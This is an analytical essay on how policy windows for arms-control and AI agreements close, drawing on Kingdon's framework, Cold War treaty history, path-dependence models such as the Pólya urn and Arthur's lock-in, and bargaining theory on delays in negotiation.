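# Whether policy windows close before agreements are reached, and how conditional pathways and go/no-go gates respond

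## What it means for a policy window to close

A policy window is the period in which governments can still adopt a policy and achieve its purpose. Agreements between states are especially at risk of missing it, because talks can run for years while weapons, leaders and the balance of power change. This has long been a problem in arms control, and people who propose limits on advanced AI now face it too. One response is to decide in advance which course to follow under which conditions, with go/no-go gates at which a plan proceeds only if it has met those conditions.

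In August 1968, the United States made the first test flights of missiles that could carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a separate target. Until then, a ban on such flights might have kept the weapon out of both superpowers' arsenals, because neither military was likely to rely on an untested system and each side could monitor the other's launches from a distance. By 1970, the United States was installing the missiles in silos. A test ban could no longer keep the weapon out of the American arsenal, and a limit on the warheads themselves was much harder to verify than a test ban, because satellites could photograph a silo but not the warheads inside the missile. The first US–Soviet agreements on strategic arms, in 1972, limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry.

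### Windows, agreements and their dates

A policy window closes when the parties can no longer adopt the policy, or when adopting it would no longer serve its purpose. The missile case mainly illustrates the second kind of closure. Washington and Moscow could still have signed a test ban in 1971, but it would not have done what the same ban would have done in 1967. Closure therefore always concerns a particular policy with a particular aim, rather than a subject as broad as "nuclear weapons". It is often gradual, with the policy becoming harder to adopt or less likely to work each month, and historians give a single date for convenience.

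An agreement is a set of terms that every necessary party has accepted. A party is necessary if its refusal would defeat the agreement's purpose. The necessary parties usually include more people than the diplomats who negotiate the terms. For example, an American president who signs a treaty still needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

An agreement can be dated by when it is signed, when it enters into force, or when it is fully carried out. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and it entered into force in June 1988, after ratification. The two sides then had three years to destroy the missiles it covered, so it had its full effect only in 1991. The dates do not always come in that order, and some never come. The SALT II treaty of 1979 never entered into force, yet both superpowers largely kept to its limits until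 1986. An agreement is in time only if it starts to work before the window closes. A test ban may start to work on the day it is signed, if the signatories stop testing at once. A scheme that depends on inspectors may take years to start working, so it can come too late even if it is signed before the window closes.

### Kingdon's three streams

The phrase "policy window" comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. His multiple streams framework, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it, is meant to explain policymaking where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. In the problem stream, officials, journalists and the public come to see a condition as a problem that calls for action. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and argue over their feasibility and cost, often with no crisis in view. The politics stream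 consists of elections, the public mood and the relative strength of political groups. The three streams run more or less independently. A window opens when they meet, that is, when people are paying attention to the problem, a workable proposal exists, and those in power have a motive to adopt it. A "policy entrepreneur", Kingdon's term for the person who joins the streams, then has a short time to do so.

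Some policy windows open on schedule, with a new administration, and others open with a disaster. *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a Commons Library guide for campaigners, relays a summary of Kingdon's reasons for why they close. A window can close because people think they have fixed the problem, they conclude that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal emerges from the competing ones. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as saying that those who fail to use a window must wait for the next.

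Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) hold that most windows for major change close before anyone exploits them. This is hard to check because unused windows leave few traces, but their advice is sensible: specialists may need to have a solution ready before an issue gets attention, because attention often moves on before anyone can work one out from scratch. However, a solution prepared early may rest on little evidence. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), one result of poor agenda management is that windows close before viable solutions have enough evidence behind them.

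Two limits of the framework matter for agreements between states. Kingdon was writing about the federal government of one country, whereas a treaty needs the streams to meet at the same time in every country whose agreement is necessary, which is much less likely. The framework is also loose. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply it superficially, without saying what the metaphor means or connecting its concepts to their findings. A study of timing then risks circular reasoning. If researchers infer that a window was open only from the fact that a policy passed, or that it had closed only from the fact that a policy failed, they cannot use the window to explain the outcome.

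### Political, technical and positional closure

Every reason Kingdon lists for a window closing concerns attention, people or the lack of an agreed proposal. His list leaves out cases where the policy is no longer useful, as happened with the test ban in 1970. It therefore helps to separate closures by what has changed.

A policy window closes politically when attention shifts or leaders change. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes an example from the history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited interceptors meant to shoot down incoming warheads. President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed such limits in the mid-1960s, and the Soviet Union at first rebuffed it. When Moscow agreed to talk in 1968, Johnson was about to leave office, and his successor, Richard Nixon, had promised voters a missile defence. By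 Kingdon's account of why windows close, this one had closed. But in August 1969 the first phase of Nixon's system passed the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote, and the administration's own hawks began to doubt that Congress would ever pay for the rest. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites per side, the Soviets accepted the idea of low limits, and Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev concluded the treaty in May 1972. Political windows can therefore reopen, sometimes under the leader who seemed to have closed them. But they do not always reopen in time, and meanwhile money and institutions become committed to whatever course governments have taken, in the extreme case to the point of lock-in.

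If a policy was meant to prevent a capability from existing, the first successful demonstration closes the window permanently, because the knowledge remains even if the hardware is destroyed. If the window closed because nobody could verify a limit any longer, better instruments or more intrusive inspection may reopen it. In the 1991 START treaty, for example, the superpowers agreed to count and inspect warheads on missiles, more than twenty years after the first tests. What a treaty permits also affects how easily the parties can verify it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts that some American officials in the ABM talks wanted a complete ban because they thought it would cover tests as well as deployment, making secret cheating almost impossible. Their opponents wanted to keep the right to test and accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating. The resulting treaty had to define in detail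 how powerful a search radar could be and how each side could test its ordinary anti-aircraft missiles.

In positional closure, the balance of power shifts so that terms which once suited both sides now suit only one, even if the technology and the politicians stay the same. How much this matters depends on why a government wanted the agreement. Officials who think a weapon is dangerous in itself tend to want a permanent limit and have no reason to drop it when the balance shifts, but those who value a limit for the advantage it gives them see it as temporary. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard belonged to the second group. They came to support a strict limit on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) sites once they believed Congress would hold the United States to two anyway, since the treaty would hold the Soviets to two as well. Within months the Senate seemed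 more willing to fund additional sites, and the Pentagon was soon asking for terms that allowed four American sites and one Soviet site. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equal limits, and the treaty survived. It also contained a clause, which the same camp had insisted on, that let either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001.

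Positional windows can reopen if the balance shifts back or the sides find something different to trade, but seldom on the old terms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the United States a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, and in return the United States promised not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. The exchange suited both countries at the time, but by 1934 Japan had given notice that it would leave the treaty.

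In practice, these kinds of closure overlap. A single test can change both what is technically possible and who is ahead. It still helps to identify which change closed the window, because that determines whether the parties should wait for better conditions, look for better means of inspection, or give up the policy and try another.

### Testing for a missed window

Many windows close without anyone having missed anything, because no agreement was ever available. A missed window is one that closed although an agreement acceptable to all necessary parties was within reach while it was open. To claim that a window was missed is to answer yes to three questions:

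1. While the window was open, did terms exist that every necessary party would have accepted?
2. Could the parties have agreed those terms, and brought them into effect, before closure?
3. Did closure, and not something else, prevent the agreement afterwards?

The first comes close to a definition by the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, Larson (1997) counts an opportunity for agreement as missed if there was at least one alternative that the parties preferred, or would have preferred, to no agreement. She argues that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible, because leaders misread the other side's motives and dismiss its signals. Her book of the same year, *Anatomy of Mistrust*, examines five possible turning points in US–Soviet relations. According to the description carried by the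 bookseller Menrva Books, its thesis is that the two sides' goals were often complementary and an agreement should have been attainable.

Whether acceptable terms existed depends on which beliefs the analyst assumes when judging what leaders "would have preferred." A leader might, for example, turn down an offer because he wrongly takes it for a trick. Correcting every false belief would make nearly any failed negotiation a missed opportunity, but correcting none would mean that mistrust could never be the reason for one, contrary to Larson's point. A workable rule is to count terms as acceptable if the leaders would have taken them with the beliefs they held, or with beliefs that some step open to them at the time could have produced. Larson names two such steps: a series of small agreements in which each side tests the other's good faith at limited risk, and unilateral concessions as part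 of a consistent policy. If neither was practicable, the distrust was as real an obstacle as any conflict of interest.

One claim that fails concerns the First World War. The historian Niall Ferguson suggested that General Ludendorff might have obtained a negotiated peace in 1918 if he had offered to give up Belgium once his spring offensive stalled. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual*, objects that the idea does not seem to have occurred to Ludendorff, and that Ferguson gives no reason to think the Allies would have responded favourably. So there is no evidence that either side would have agreed. Good evidence would be the kind that survives from the ABM talks, such as instructions to negotiators, offers and replies, and a Senate vote count.

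The second question is about time, and the three dates are needed to answer it. The third helps avoid the common mistake of treating every delay as a closure. Johnson did not get his ABM talks in 1968, but Nixon got a treaty four years later, so the lapse only postponed that policy. The delay may still have mattered elsewhere, since multiple-warhead missiles first flew in 1968. A case also fails the third question if the agreement would have collapsed anyway, for example because the legislature was as hostile before the closure as after it.

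All three answers rest on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who edited a 1996 volume on their use in world politics, proposed criteria for telling good ones from bad. An analyst should state exactly what changes and what follows from it. The change must not undermine the reasoning that connects it to the result, and it should alter as little known history as possible. The argument should fit accepted theory and yield predictions that new evidence could contradict. Lebow keeps most of these criteria but thinks the demand for accepted theory is unrealistic because international relations has none. That seems right, and dropping the demand matters little for the study of missed windows, which depends more on documents than on theory.

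Lebow also asks what else the hypothetical change would have altered. If Nixon had won the 1960 election, for example, he might well have sent American forces into the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. With Castro gone, there would have been no Soviet missiles in Cuba the next year, which undermines the claim that Nixon would have bombed them. Lebow thinks analysts should also ask whether later events would have undone the result. An arms agreement that the next government would have abandoned is a poor example of a missed window.

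The probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier ones happened. Lebow notes that five steps at 50% each give about 3%, and eight give less than half of one percent. An analyst who is 70% sure of each of the three answers above should be only about 34% sure that the window was missed (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). However, the analyst should not push this figure too low. Lebow warns that the improbability of any one alternative history does not show that the actual one was bound to happen. The first question also requires only some acceptable terms, not one particular draft, and the chance that at least one of several possible treaties would have been acceptable is higher than the chance for any one of them.

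Hindsight distorts all of these estimates, and it can do so in either direction. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome have trouble recalling that they were once unsure of it, so a failed negotiation looks doomed from the start. The usual corrective is to describe how events might have gone differently, which works but may overcorrect. Tetlock and Lebow asked three groups of foreign policy experts how inevitable the Cuban missile crisis was. The first group received no extra material, the second was given three junctures at which events might have turned, and the third was given the same junctures with arguments for the plausibility of each. The more of this material the experts had, the less inevitable they judged the history to be. People also tend to overrate vividly described scenarios, so an account of how a failed treaty could have succeeded can persuade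 through its detail alone.

In another experiment, they asked experts when some peaceful end to the crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent end became impossible. The two questions logically have the same answer, but the experts gave systematically different ones, and saw more contingency when they considered the violent alternatives. Anyone dating the closure of a policy window can likewise ask both when failure became certain and when agreement became impossible. If the two dates are years apart, some of the gap comes from the wording, and neither date is very reliable.

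Closed archives also leave mistakes uncorrected. Former Kennedy administration officials and many scholars long believed that Nikita Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba because he doubted Kennedy's resolve. According to Lebow, evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggested instead that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve and expected an invasion. For some twenty-five years, careful people had been wrong about what the other side wanted, which is the subject of the first question.

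## How early choices become hard to reverse

Governments that miss a policy window usually go on to build the weapon they might have banned and train people to use it, and each year of this tends to make stopping more expensive. Social scientists call the general problem path dependence, which means that later outcomes depend on the order or content of earlier choices. Its best-known source is increasing returns, where each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely or more rewarding.

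### The Pólya urn

A simple game named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how early events can shift the odds of later ones. An urn holds one red ball and one white ball. A player draws one at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Red and white are equally likely on the first draw. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one white, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. After two reds, the chance of a third is 3/4. The first three draws are therefore all red in one game out of four (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), compared with a one in eight chance of three heads in three tosses of a fair coin.

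Over a very long game, the red share settles at a value p that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sequence red, red, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and white, red, red has the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. In general, any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such sequences. The product is 1/(n+1), so every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely.

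Suppose the first three draws are red. The game behaves as if someone had picked p at random beforehand and each draw then came up red with probability p. Three reds have probability p³, so the plausibility of each value of p is now proportional to p³. This gives the density 4p³, known as the Beta(4,1) distribution. Its mean is 80%, and the chance that red ends up with more than half is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%.

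The same three reds would hardly matter after a hundred draws. If those draws had split evenly, the urn would hold 51 balls of each colour, and three more reds would bring the count to 54 to 51. The long-run share of red would then follow a Beta(54,51) distribution, with a mean of 51.4% and about a 62% chance of exceeding one half. The three reds would raise the expected share by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 30 at the start.

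Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that the urn's future depends on how many balls of each colour it holds, not on the order in which they were drawn. Someone who finds 54 reds and 51 whites can predict later draws equally well without knowing which came first. An early red makes later reds more likely, but a run of whites can still cancel that effect. Page calls such processes "phat-dependent", rearranging the letters of "path" because the order of earlier outcomes does not matter.

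### Arthur's competing technologies

The urn can settle at any mixture, but many real contests end with a single winner. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer, who arrive one at a time in random order. R-types prefer A and S-types prefer B, but both value a technology more if more people already use it. Suppose each buyer's preference is worth 5 points and each earlier adopter adds 2. If A leads by two adopters, an S-type still buys B, because the lead is worth only 4 points to her. If A leads by three, the lead is worth 6, and she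 buys A. From then on both types buy A, so its lead keeps growing.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that technology A's lead is a random walk between two absorbing barriers, from which it never returns. Here the barriers are a lead of three for either side. When A's lead is x, the standard formula for such walks gives it a (x + 3)/6 chance of taking the whole market. The first buyer's choice therefore wins two times out of three, and the average contest ends after nine buyers. With diminishing returns, the barriers would push the walk back towards the middle, and the two technologies would split the market.

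Arthur concludes that the winning technology need not be the better one in the long run, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. In the numerical example, when A leads by three, a subsidy of just over 1 point is enough to bring an S-type buyer back to B. When A leads by fifty, it takes more than 95 points for each such buyer. The subsidy needed to reverse this kind of lock-in therefore rises with delay. But the model exaggerates how helpless governments are, because they can wait, bargain and pay each other to change course. In the model, buyers cannot wait, and nobody owns either technology or sets its price.

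### Increasing returns in politics

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur and argues that they are widespread in politics. First, high set-up costs give people a reason to stay with what they have. Second, people get better at using a system with practice. Third, many systems are worth more when others use them. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.Net, gives the example of a railway that benefits when neighbouring railways use the same track gauge. Fourth, people back the option they expect to win, which helps it win.

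In politics, joining a party or a campaign is worthwhile mainly if many others join. Laws bind even those who dislike them, so people build careers and organisations around the existing rules. Those who hold power can rewrite the rules to keep it. Because no price or profit figure shows that a policy is failing, its supporters can keep interpreting the evidence in its favour.

Pierson thinks such courses are also harder to correct in politics than in markets, because a bad firm loses customers to rivals but a government agency seldom has any. Politicians also have short horizons, and the burden of changing course falls on current officeholders while their successors get the benefit. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on a pensions shortfall expected in 2010, because it would be somebody else's problem. The people who design institutions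 often deliberately make them hard to change, to bind their rivals. Such resistance to change can help arms control, because a treaty that enters into force early can become entrenched just as a weapon can.

Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of very large American voluntary associations as evidence of persistence. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 kept more than 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups) as members for at least five decades. The figures fit his account but do not establish it, since an association may also last because people still want what it offers. Pierson concedes that there are usually too few historical cases for a firm test.

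Page goes further and argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. He shows they are not necessary with an urn containing four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one; green and brown likewise add each other. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. Yet the long-run split between the red-maroon pair and the green-brown pair depends on the early draws, as in the Pólya urn. He shows they are not sufficient with an urn in which each colour becomes more likely when drawn, but brown gains so much more that it always takes over. He thinks the petrol car beat the electric car in this way a century ago and would have done so in almost any rerun of history.

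He also distinguishes between history affecting what happens along the way and history affecting the long-run result. The route of American settlers across the continent depended on events such as the California gold rush, but they would probably have reached the Pacific anyway. Similarly, a missed window may affect which country gets a weapon first but not whether several countries eventually have it. Finding increasing returns in an arms programme therefore doesn't show that an early ban would have changed the long-run result.

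### How a programme entrenches itself

Page suggests looking for constraints as well as increasing returns, because money, space and political capital used for one project are not available for another. Past investment can also make a choice hard to reverse. Suppose a missile would cost $10 billion and an alternative $6 billion. Once the government has spent $7 billion on the missile, finishing it costs only $3 billion, while the alternative still costs $6 billion. Even a government that follows economists' advice to ignore money already spent will finish the missile. Pierson dislikes the term "sunk costs" here because the old investment still yields benefits, and any replacement would need a large new one.

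A programme also gives contractors, officers and legislators with factories in their districts a stake in continuing it. They know what they would lose, whereas the people who would benefit from a ban are scattered and may not know they would benefit. Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber in 1977, but test flights continued, and in 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered 100 of a modified version. Continued testing made the revival easier, though it is hard to say how much of the revival was due to the bomber's supporters and how much to the change of president.

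Knowledge of how to build a weapon outlasts the factories and contracts, but nobody has to use it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recounts the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a military technology to a door. Inventing the technology opens the door, adopting it means going through, and people decide whether to take each step. A ban on use can therefore still make sense after a ban on invention has failed.

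Rivals' reactions also make early choices harder to reverse. If one state deploys a weapon and another answers with its own, neither can safely give up its weapon alone, even if both regret having started. They have to change course together. Pierson notes that the British government could switch the country to metric measures because the main difficulty was getting everyone to move at once, and it had the authority to set a common rule. States have no such authority above them, so they must negotiate the change.

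Even governments that want to stop may no longer be able to check on each other, as happened once multiple-warhead missiles were in their silos. Dispersal and concealment can also prevent these checks.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained the problem with acting early to avoid a harder reversal later. While a technology is new, governments could control it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and control is slow and expensive. In the urn example, three draws would affect the outcome most at the start, when nobody knows which colour is better.

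Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. Within two years some public-health experts were warning that the exhaust could slowly poison people in cities. They could not prove it, and governments did not have enough evidence to overcome the manufacturers' resistance, so sales continued. By the time regulators began to phase lead out in the 1970s, refineries and engines had been designed around it for decades, and it stayed legal in fuel for American road vehicles until the end of 1995.

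*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes a similar pattern in AI policy. It argues that the field is flexible while it is young but will probably become rigid as public perceptions and interests settle, so researchers should cooperate on shared policy goals before then. Stix and Maas answer the case for waiting until the technology is clearer by arguing that early policy work may stay useful for longer than expected. This is plausible for basic tasks such as setting up inspection bodies, but less so for detailed technical limits. They also warn that an early framing of the problem can itself become locked in, so acting early could entrench the wrong rule. Collingridge's answer was to prefer choices that are easy to correct, which keeps options open while governments learn.

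### The keyboard dispute

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early choices decide the outcome but do no harm, as when a country drives on the left instead of the right. In the second, people regret the outcome, although their choice was reasonable given what they knew. In the third, people end up with a worse option even though they could have known of a better one and had a feasible way to get it. Only the third involves a remediable error, and they believe markets make it rare because an investor who spots the better option can profit by backing it.

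The most famous test case is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it became standard in the late nineteenth century through a series of accidents, then remained standard despite better layouts, above all one that August Dvorak patented in 1936. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which the gains from retraining typists on Dvorak's layout soon repaid the cost.

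Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy's comparison was badly controlled and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, may have been involved in it. They pointed to a 1956 government study in which typists retrained on his layout did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra training. If these criticisms are right, QWERTY may owe its survival to history, but that survival doesn't prove that adopting it was a costly mistake. Many accounts still present the mistake as fact, including one by IIASA, the research institute that issued Arthur's 1983 paper.

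David later answered that path dependence concerns how outcomes come about and does not require them to be inefficient. Page replied that early sales matter because most people need only one keyboard. In his model, if typists were happy to own both kinds, each would spread regardless of which sold first.

Pierson's answer is the most useful for agreements between states. He observes that the mechanisms Liebowitz and Margolis rely on, such as patents and capital markets, do not exist for political institutions. No investor can buy the future benefits of an arms treaty and pay today's politicians to sign it. Remediable errors should therefore be more common in politics than in markets, although Pierson argues this but does not count cases. The objection is still a fair test for missed windows. If leaders in 1968, for example, could not have known that a limit was worth having, its absence is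 second-degree path dependence rather than a remediable error.

### Costly and impossible reversal

Page uses a theorem about random processes to show how much a claim of permanent lock-in requires. The theorem applies to systems with a finite number of possible states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. If such a system can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route, its starting point has no effect on the long-run pattern. Anyone who claims that an early choice had permanent effects must therefore explain which condition fails, for example by naming a state the system cannot return to. Page adds that a return may take so long that the theorem has no practical use.

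Most lock-in makes a choice difficult to reverse, but not impossible. Drivers cannot change sides of the road one by one, and Swedish voters rejected a change from left to right by a large majority in 1955. Parliament ordered it anyway in 1963, and after years of preparation the whole country switched on one morning in 1967. The change was still difficult, but the government had become willing to make it. Pierson likewise expects change when new conditions weaken whatever was holding the old course in place, such as a lobby's influence or a rival's threat.

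A choice is irreversible only when no amount of money or political will can restore the earlier state, and whether that matters depends on the policy's aim. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Dismantling the bombs could not erase its scientists' experience of building them, so a policy meant to keep that knowledge from arising had permanently failed, but a policy meant to keep the country free of nuclear weapons could still succeed. When reversal can still achieve a policy's aim, a government needs to estimate how much money and political will it would require and how long it would take.

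## Why agreements take so long to reach

Reversing a weapons programme usually costs more each year, so governments have a reason to settle early. Yet arms control talks often run for years, even when both sides expect to gain from an agreement.

### How long talks last

The best-known East–West talks of the Cold War took anything from twenty months to more than fifteen years.

| Talks | Period | Time taken | Result |
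|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | 1957–63 | 6 years | Partial ban |
| SALT I (strategic arms) | 1969–72 | 2½ years | Agreement |
| SALT II | 1972–79 | Nearly 7 years | Treaty signed but never in force |
| Intermediate-range missiles (INF) | 1980–87 | 7 years, with a break | Treaty |
| Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (troops in Europe) | 1973–89 | Over 15 years | None |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1989–90 | 20 months | Treaty |

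How long an agreement took depends heavily on when the count begins. SALT I took more than eight years if counted from January 1964, when Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic missiles. Famous talks may also be longer and harder than most.

In *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, Nelson (2013) assembled a broader dataset of 43 negotiations between 1945 and 2010. It includes talks that failed, which many studies of treaties leave out, but not proposals that never led to talks. Nelson found that governments with modest goals reached agreement faster, but that their agreements were less durable. SALT I, for example, was easier to conclude because it was limited in scope and duration, but it also lapsed sooner. Nelson attributes the lasting success of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe to its intrusive confidence-building measures. That judgement has not held up, since Russia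 had already suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

According to Nelson, the troop talks that preceded that treaty dragged on because senior leaders took little interest in them, saw no pressing threat, and had no proposal that would have reduced the threat they did see. In many other talks, leaders waited even though they cared a great deal.

### Holding out for better terms

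Governments that want to cooperate must first agree on terms and then make sure that everyone keeps them. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time helps with enforcement, because a state that cheats today loses many years of the other side's cooperation. But *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) showed that the same expectation can also make the terms harder to settle. If a treaty will last for decades, so will any advantage written into it, and a government may be willing to wait a long time for better terms.

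In his model, two states can choose between only two deals, each of which favours one of them, and both lose out until one gives in. Suppose each state loses 5 points a year without an agreement, while the worse deal gives it 0 points a year and the better one gives it 1. Either deal is then much better than none. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, getting the better deal instead of the worse one is worth 10 points today (1/0.1). Waiting makes sense only if the other side is likely enough to concede. At a concession rate of 0.5 a year, waiting and conceding are equally good, because the expected gain from waiting (0.5 × 10) equals the 5 points a year lost. If both states concede at that rate, the average wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63% (1 − e⁻¹).

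If leaders discount the future by only 2% a year, the extra point is worth 50 points today. Each state will then wait even if the other concedes at a rate of only 0.1 a year. The average wait rises to five years, and the chance of agreement within one year falls to 18%. In general, the average wait is d/[r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)] years, where d is the gap between the two deals, r is the discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses from going without agreement. The wait is shorter when the deals are more alike or when having no deal hurts more. These are the longest average waits the model allows for given values, and one side may also give in at once.

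States also wait because they are uncertain how much delay hurts the other side. In a second version of the model, each state knows how many points a year it loses without an agreement, but knows only that the other loses between 1 and 2. A state that loses 2 points a year gives in immediately. At a 10% discount rate, one that loses 1.5 points holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.2 for about eleven. A state that loses little from delay cannot prove it by saying so, because a state that loses more would say the same. It has to show it by waiting, and the talks end when the other state gives in.

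Real negotiators can usually compromise, which the model does not allow. Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer once compromise is possible. In models that allow it, states that know each other's position usually settle at once, but those with private information may still hold out.

Fearon's main historical example is the early Cold War. In a June 1955 memo, John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials at the time preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. If he is right, no acceptable terms existed and nobody missed a window. Fearon's reading is that such terms may have existed, but American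 officials expected better ones later. The memo supports Fearon, at least for Dulles, who would have had no reason to protect his bargaining power unless he expected to bargain.

Fearon also explains why disputes over terms may look more important than they are. Governments that expect the other side to cheat undetected seldom bargain seriously, so researchers who study only serious talks will see many quarrels over terms and few over enforcement. Fearon's central prediction is that the longer governments expect an agreement to last, the longer they will take to reach it. He compares broad types of cases, such as border disputes, which often drag on and whose settlements governments expect to last, and short-term currency agreements. He does not test the prediction on a large set of cases.

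### What deadlines do

A deadline can end a contest of this kind, though usually only at the last moment. In the 1980s Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker ran laboratory experiments in which pairs of anonymous players bargained by computer over lottery tickets for a cash prize. If the time limit passed without agreement, neither player could win. Many pairs settled in the final seconds, and some ran out of time. Before the deadline, players lost nothing by waiting, and the other player might still concede.

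Trade negotiators behave similarly, but they have also learned to ignore deadlines that can be extended. Fearon recounts that the deadlines negotiators set for themselves in the Kennedy Round of world trade talks had little effect. The key concessions came in May 1967, just before the US president's negotiating authority from Congress expired. His administration had not asked for an extension, which helped convince the other governments that the deadline was real. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, talks over farm subsidies collapsed in December 1990 as that authority was expiring. Congress allowed more time, but the new deadline of June 1993 also passed, and the parties did not settle until December 1993.

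Fearon's model suggests that states will settle faster if the benefits of cooperation will soon disappear, for example when central banks act together to steady a currency. A policy window is different, because a treaty signed just before it closes may bring benefits for decades. States can still gain by holding out for better terms until the last day, so a known closing date may delay agreement until then. Most policy windows have no known closing date, so neither side can tell when waiting has become too dangerous.

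### When one side is getting stronger

Two states may agree on what would be fair and still fail to settle, because one of them will soon be strong enough to ignore the terms. Suppose two rivals share 100 points of benefit a year for two years. If they fight in the first year, the winner takes everything for both years, and each side loses 20 points from the fighting. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now, so it expects 120 points from a war (0.7 × 200 − 20). In the second year its chance falls to 30%, and it would expect only 10 points from a war (0.3 × 100 − 20), so its rival would have no reason to offer it more than 10. Even if the rival gave up all 100 points in the first year, the declining state would get only 110, so it fights in the first year for the expected 120.

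Both states would be better off if the rival paid 25 points in the second year. The declining state would get 125 points in total and the rival would get 75, compared with the 40 it expects from war. But the rival cannot bind itself to pay once it is stronger. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states want a guarantee that they know would be worthless. Further talks do not help because neither state is hiding information.

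In arms control, the alternative to agreement is more often an arms race than a war, but the problem is the same. The rising state gains by postponing any limit until it is stronger, and the declining state has little reason to make concessions now in return for restraint later. An agreement becomes possible if the shift in power slows, or if the treaty prevents the shift by capping the forces that would cause it. The declining state can also spread its concessions over many years and stop them if the rising state breaks its word.

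### Why a nuclear deal may fail early and succeed later

A state with a nuclear programme may turn down a good offer because it expects a better one. In a 2018 theory, Bas and Coe argue that outsiders can end such a programme by offering concessions only if a damaging conflict would otherwise follow. They conclude that a deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when outsiders believe it is close to success, and less likely in between.

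A state that breaks an early deal faces sanctions, while one that breaks a late deal faces immediate conflict, which is a stronger deterrent. But a late deal must also offer the state more. Suppose a state could receive 30 points for stopping now, or lose 5 points by carrying on for a 60% chance of reaching the late stage and receiving 60 points there. It expects 31 points from carrying on (0.6 × 60 − 5), so it rejects the early offer. With a 50% chance, it would expect only 25 and accept.

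The outsiders also have a commitment problem. They would like to say that their early offer is final, but the government knows they will offer more once it is close to having a bomb. This may be one reason negotiations with North Korea and Iran took so long. A deal may still be possible after the government refuses the early offer, but any agreement will then come when there is least time left to correct a mistake.

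States can agree without delay even in this kind of bargaining. Spaniel (2019) models a rising state that can build nuclear weapons at a cost. When that cost is moderate, its rival offers concessions worth as much as the programme, and the rising state accepts them immediately. The rival keeps making concessions because the rising state can resume its programme if they stop. The two models differ in whether the state can expect more by waiting, so negotiators need to know what the state expects them to offer next year.

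### Inspection and military secrets

Governments often say they are reluctant to sign because they fear the other side will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this explanation incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. They think states refuse this access because inspectors would also learn things that might help an enemy attack or outbuild them. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep to the deal.

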